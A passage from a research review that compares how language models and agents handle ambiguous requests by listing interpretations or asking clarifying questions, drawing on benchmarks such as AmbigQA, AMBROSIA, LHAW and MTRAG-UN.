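| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

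The ten models judged between 15.0% and 80.3% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them. Retrieved passages made eight models ask less often about ambiguous questions and did not change how often the other two asked.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it. The results for clear questions weaken this conclusion. GPT-4o called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 61.9% of the clear ones. The gap was at most 25 points for every model, and only 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of the apparent recognition therefore reflects a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so on about three in five clear questions. In the answering test, the models were also told to answer, which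 probably discouraged them from asking questions.

All ten models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones also tend to answer first. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests without mentioning the ambiguity, and both usually attempted an answer in the first turn. On AmbigQA, Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, slightly more than GPT-5.4, although conversations averaged only 1.26 points to settle. Saparina and Lapata found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given an ordinary prompt, never asked a question or mentioned an ambiguity.

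Models can fail to ask for clarification even when told to. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on conversations about a set of documents. The prompt told the models to say they needed more information if a question was underspecified, but they still tended to assume one plausible reading and answer it.

### Benchmarks with a simulated user

CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, tests whether models can identify and clarify ambiguous requests. Newer benchmarks also simulate the user's reply, so they can measure what happens after the model asks a clarifying question.

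Dutta and colleagues give their simulated user a short list of preferences that together pick out one reading. For "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", the only preference might be that the user means the Brazilian Ronaldo. If the model answers about Cristiano Ronaldo, the user corrects it and the benchmark records a wrong assumption. If the model asks which Ronaldo, the user answers. If it asks about something not on the list, such as the competition, the user tells it to use its best judgement and the benchmark records an irrelevant question. A question about something already asked or settled counts as a repeated question.

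The penalty for an irrelevant question grows as the conversation goes on. If a request has I sensible readings and the user has k preferences, r of which are already settled, each irrelevant question adds:

1 / I^(1 − r/k)

With two readings and one preference, the penalty for an irrelevant question is 1/2 before the user clarifies which Ronaldo they mean and 1 afterwards. The published averages for irrelevant questions are sums of these weights, so they understate the number of questions.

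The *clean interaction rate* is the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. The table shows GPT-5.4's clean interaction rate and accuracy, both in percent, under three prompts.

| Prompt | AmbigQA, clean | AmbigQA, accuracy | AMBROSIA, clean | AMBROSIA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.8 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| Ask whenever a request is ambiguous | 24.6 | 59.8 | 17.4 | 61.7 |
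| Optimised prompt | 39.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 | 68.7 |

Although the instruction to ask prevented many wrong assumptions, it lowered the clean rate because the model asked repeated and irrelevant questions instead. For example, after the user had explained what "why" meant in a question, the model kept dividing that meaning into finer ones and asking about each. Dutta and colleagues wrote the optimised prompt by having an AI coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and add instructions against them. Those conversations came from the same benchmarks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other requests.

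Dutta and colleagues hold a separate conversation for every reading, which gives 3,649 conversations for 1,142 AmbigQA questions. A model that never asked, and always answered the same valid reading first, would guess right in one conversation per question, for a clean rate of 1,142 / 3,649, or 31.3%. GPT-5.4 without guidance scored almost exactly the same. On AMBROSIA, this baseline would score 42.4%. GPT-5.4 scored lower, probably because some of its first queries fitted no valid reading, and even the optimised prompt beat the baseline by only about two points.

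The simulated user's restricted vocabulary makes the results easier to reproduce. When Dutta and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker Phi-4 to simulate the user, GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed, from 61.7% to 62.2%. With an ordinary simulated user, the same replacement lowered it from 63.2% to 45.4%. However, the preferences come from the benchmarks' own reference sets. If a set lacks a valid reading, the benchmark marks a sensible question about that reading as irrelevant.

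The benchmark also can't score a list fairly. Dutta and colleagues did not test replies that give several interpretations with their answers, but say they would treat each answer as a separate assumption. A complete list of three interpretations would then contain two wrong assumptions, whichever one the user meant. The clean interaction rate would therefore give a good list zero, just as set scores give zero to a good clarifying question.

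### Agents that lack information

When an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, asks a question, its work can stop until someone replies. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from complete ones, such as a file's location or the threshold for a "top" customer. They then ran agents on each task to see whether the missing information mattered. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, who had the original instructions and would discuss only what was missing.

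The benchmark measures how often an agent asks questions, how much its success rate rises when it can ask them, and the gain per question. On tasks involving many software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points, from 42% to 74% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.7 questions per run, twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On code repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

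Agents changed their behaviour when Pu and colleagues described the user differently. When told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs and completed 64.9% of the intermediate steps. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and completed 56.0%. It completed 39.3% without any answers, so each question it asked the executive added more completed steps on average.

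These results support asking a clarifying question when information is missing, but they don't compare asking with listing interpretations. Pu and colleagues distinguish requests that lack information from requests with several valid readings, and their benchmark covers only the first kind. If an instruction leaves out a file's location, the agent may have no short list of candidates to offer.

### Conversations about documents

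SemEval-2026 Task 8, a research competition based on the work of Rosenthal and colleagues, mixes underspecified questions with ordinary ones. According to the organisers' page, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, systems received no labels showing which questions had an answer in the documents, so they had to decide when to ask for clarification.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that placed first among 26 teams. Seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o mini chose the one that the documents best supported. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.79 on answerable questions and 0.37 on underspecified ones. The score combines similarity to a reference reply, a judge model's rating and faithfulness to the documents, so 0.37 is not the share of underspecified questions on which the system asked for clarification.

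The selection rule may have made the problem worse, because the documents can fully support an answer to a reading the user didn't mean. Bondarenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. One of the seven models, GLM-4.6, scored 0.34 on underspecified questions with detailed instructions and 0.38 with four worked examples, a small difference given that there were only 78 such questions.

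In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal and colleagues instead use a judge model to decide whether a reply to an underspecified question asks for clarification. Under the judge's instructions, mentioning missing information without asking for it doesn't count, so a reply that only listed every reading with its answer would probably fail.

### Listing and asking on the same requests

Three experiments compare the two approaches directly. Saparina and Lapata compared IntentRL, their model trained to list interpretations, with ACT, a system by Chen and colleagues (2025) that learns to ask clarifying questions. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, and ACT's scored 75.1. These scores measure closeness in meaning, not the percentage of correct answers. IntentRL builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and ACT on the older, 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, so the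 difference in scores could come from the base models as well as from the choice between listing and asking.

A second comparison by Saparina and Lapata removes this problem by using the same model for both. In the asking version, the model writes an open-ended question, sometimes with a list of interpretations to work from. A much larger Qwen3 model then supplies every reply that different users might give, and the first model answers each one. Pooling the answers gives an all-found score that is comparable with the score for a list. The scores are percentages of ambiguous requests:

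| Method | Abg-CoQA | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3, list | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3, question | 36.6 | 8.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3, question based on IntentRL's list | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| IntentRL, question based on its own list | 55.3 | 63.4 |
| IntentRL, list | 61.0 | 74.1 |

IntentRL found every answer more often by listing interpretations than by asking a question, but Saparina and Lapata had trained it only to list. Without training, neither approach was better on both benchmarks. Giving the untrained model IntentRL's interpretations raised how often it found every answer after asking from 8.4% to 59.5% on AMBROSIA, so a good list can also help a model ask a better question.

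Some questions targeted the wrong source of ambiguity. In other cases, the simulated users failed to give every plausible reply, which lowered the score for asking even though the question itself was not the problem. The experiment included no clear requests, so it does not measure the downside of asking when there is nothing to clarify.

Xu and colleagues compared Decide-Then-Answer, which answers each reading it identifies, with a method that asks the user to choose a reading. They tested clear requests as well as open ones and counted turns. Both methods used the same first call to decide whether a request was open, so they differed only in what they did next. The simulated user had one reading in mind. If the first reply did not show that reading, the user stated it in one more turn and the model answered again.

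On AMBROSIA, answering every reading took 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and on Xu and colleagues' own request sets it took 40.8 fewer. It also led to a correct final answer for 9.1 more requests per 100 on AMBROSIA and 3.4 more on the request sets. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the extra answer that asking requires, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Answering every reading took 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request.

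At least 15 of the 35 saved turns must have come from clear questions. Xu and colleagues assumed that one in five AMBROSIA questions is ambiguous, and each request can save at most one turn, so the 20 ambiguous questions in every 100 can account for at most 20 saved turns. When the first call wrongly classifies a clear question as ambiguous, asking for clarification adds a whole turn for the user, while listing interpretations only adds an entry to read.

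Counting turns also favours the list because the simulated user always recognises the intended interpretation and spends no time looking for it. A real analyst might misread an entry or choose the first plausible number. Xu and colleagues reconstructed the asking method from the documentation of commercial products, and the products themselves may behave differently from the reconstruction.

### When to list and when to ask

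The experiments support using a list when there are few interpretations and each takes little work to answer. Ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA and AMBROSIA have between two and three interpretations on average, and answering each additional one takes a sentence or a database query. But all the users in these experiments were simulated, so it is unclear which format people prefer.

The case for asking when there are many readings is mostly an argument. Suppose reading each unwanted entry costs the user e seconds and answering a question costs t seconds. If the user reads the whole list, a list of n readings is quicker when:

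(n − 1) × e < t

If each entry takes 10 seconds and a question takes 60, a list is quicker for up to six readings. A question takes longer (t is larger) when the user has left an agent to work alone. The calculation leaves out the time and computation needed to produce the answers, which matter if each reading requires a long search or a demanding analysis.

The reference replies that Rosenthal and colleagues wrote follow a similar pattern. If there are two or three options, the reply describes or answers each one. If there are about four to eight, it only names them, and if there are more, it asks an open question. Every reply ends by asking the user for more information. Rosenthal and colleagues chose these thresholds but did not test whether users do better with them.

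The argument for asking is stronger when an action has serious consequences or is hard to undo. In a post about the *LHAW* benchmark, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) note that agents' failures on long tasks are often irreversible. If a user says "Send the report to the team" and there are two teams, an agent can't safely send it to both and let the user pick afterwards. If it shows both options before sending anything, it is asking a clarifying question. None of these experiments compared listing interpretations with asking a question when the action was irreversible.

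Saparina and Lapata think the best approach is probably to combine the two, by offering the interpretations as a multiple-choice question and letting the user type another if none fits. The user would not have to know the options in advance, and if the list left out the intended interpretation, the user would send one more message instead of getting a wrong answer. Their experiment did not test this version, since its questions were open-ended.
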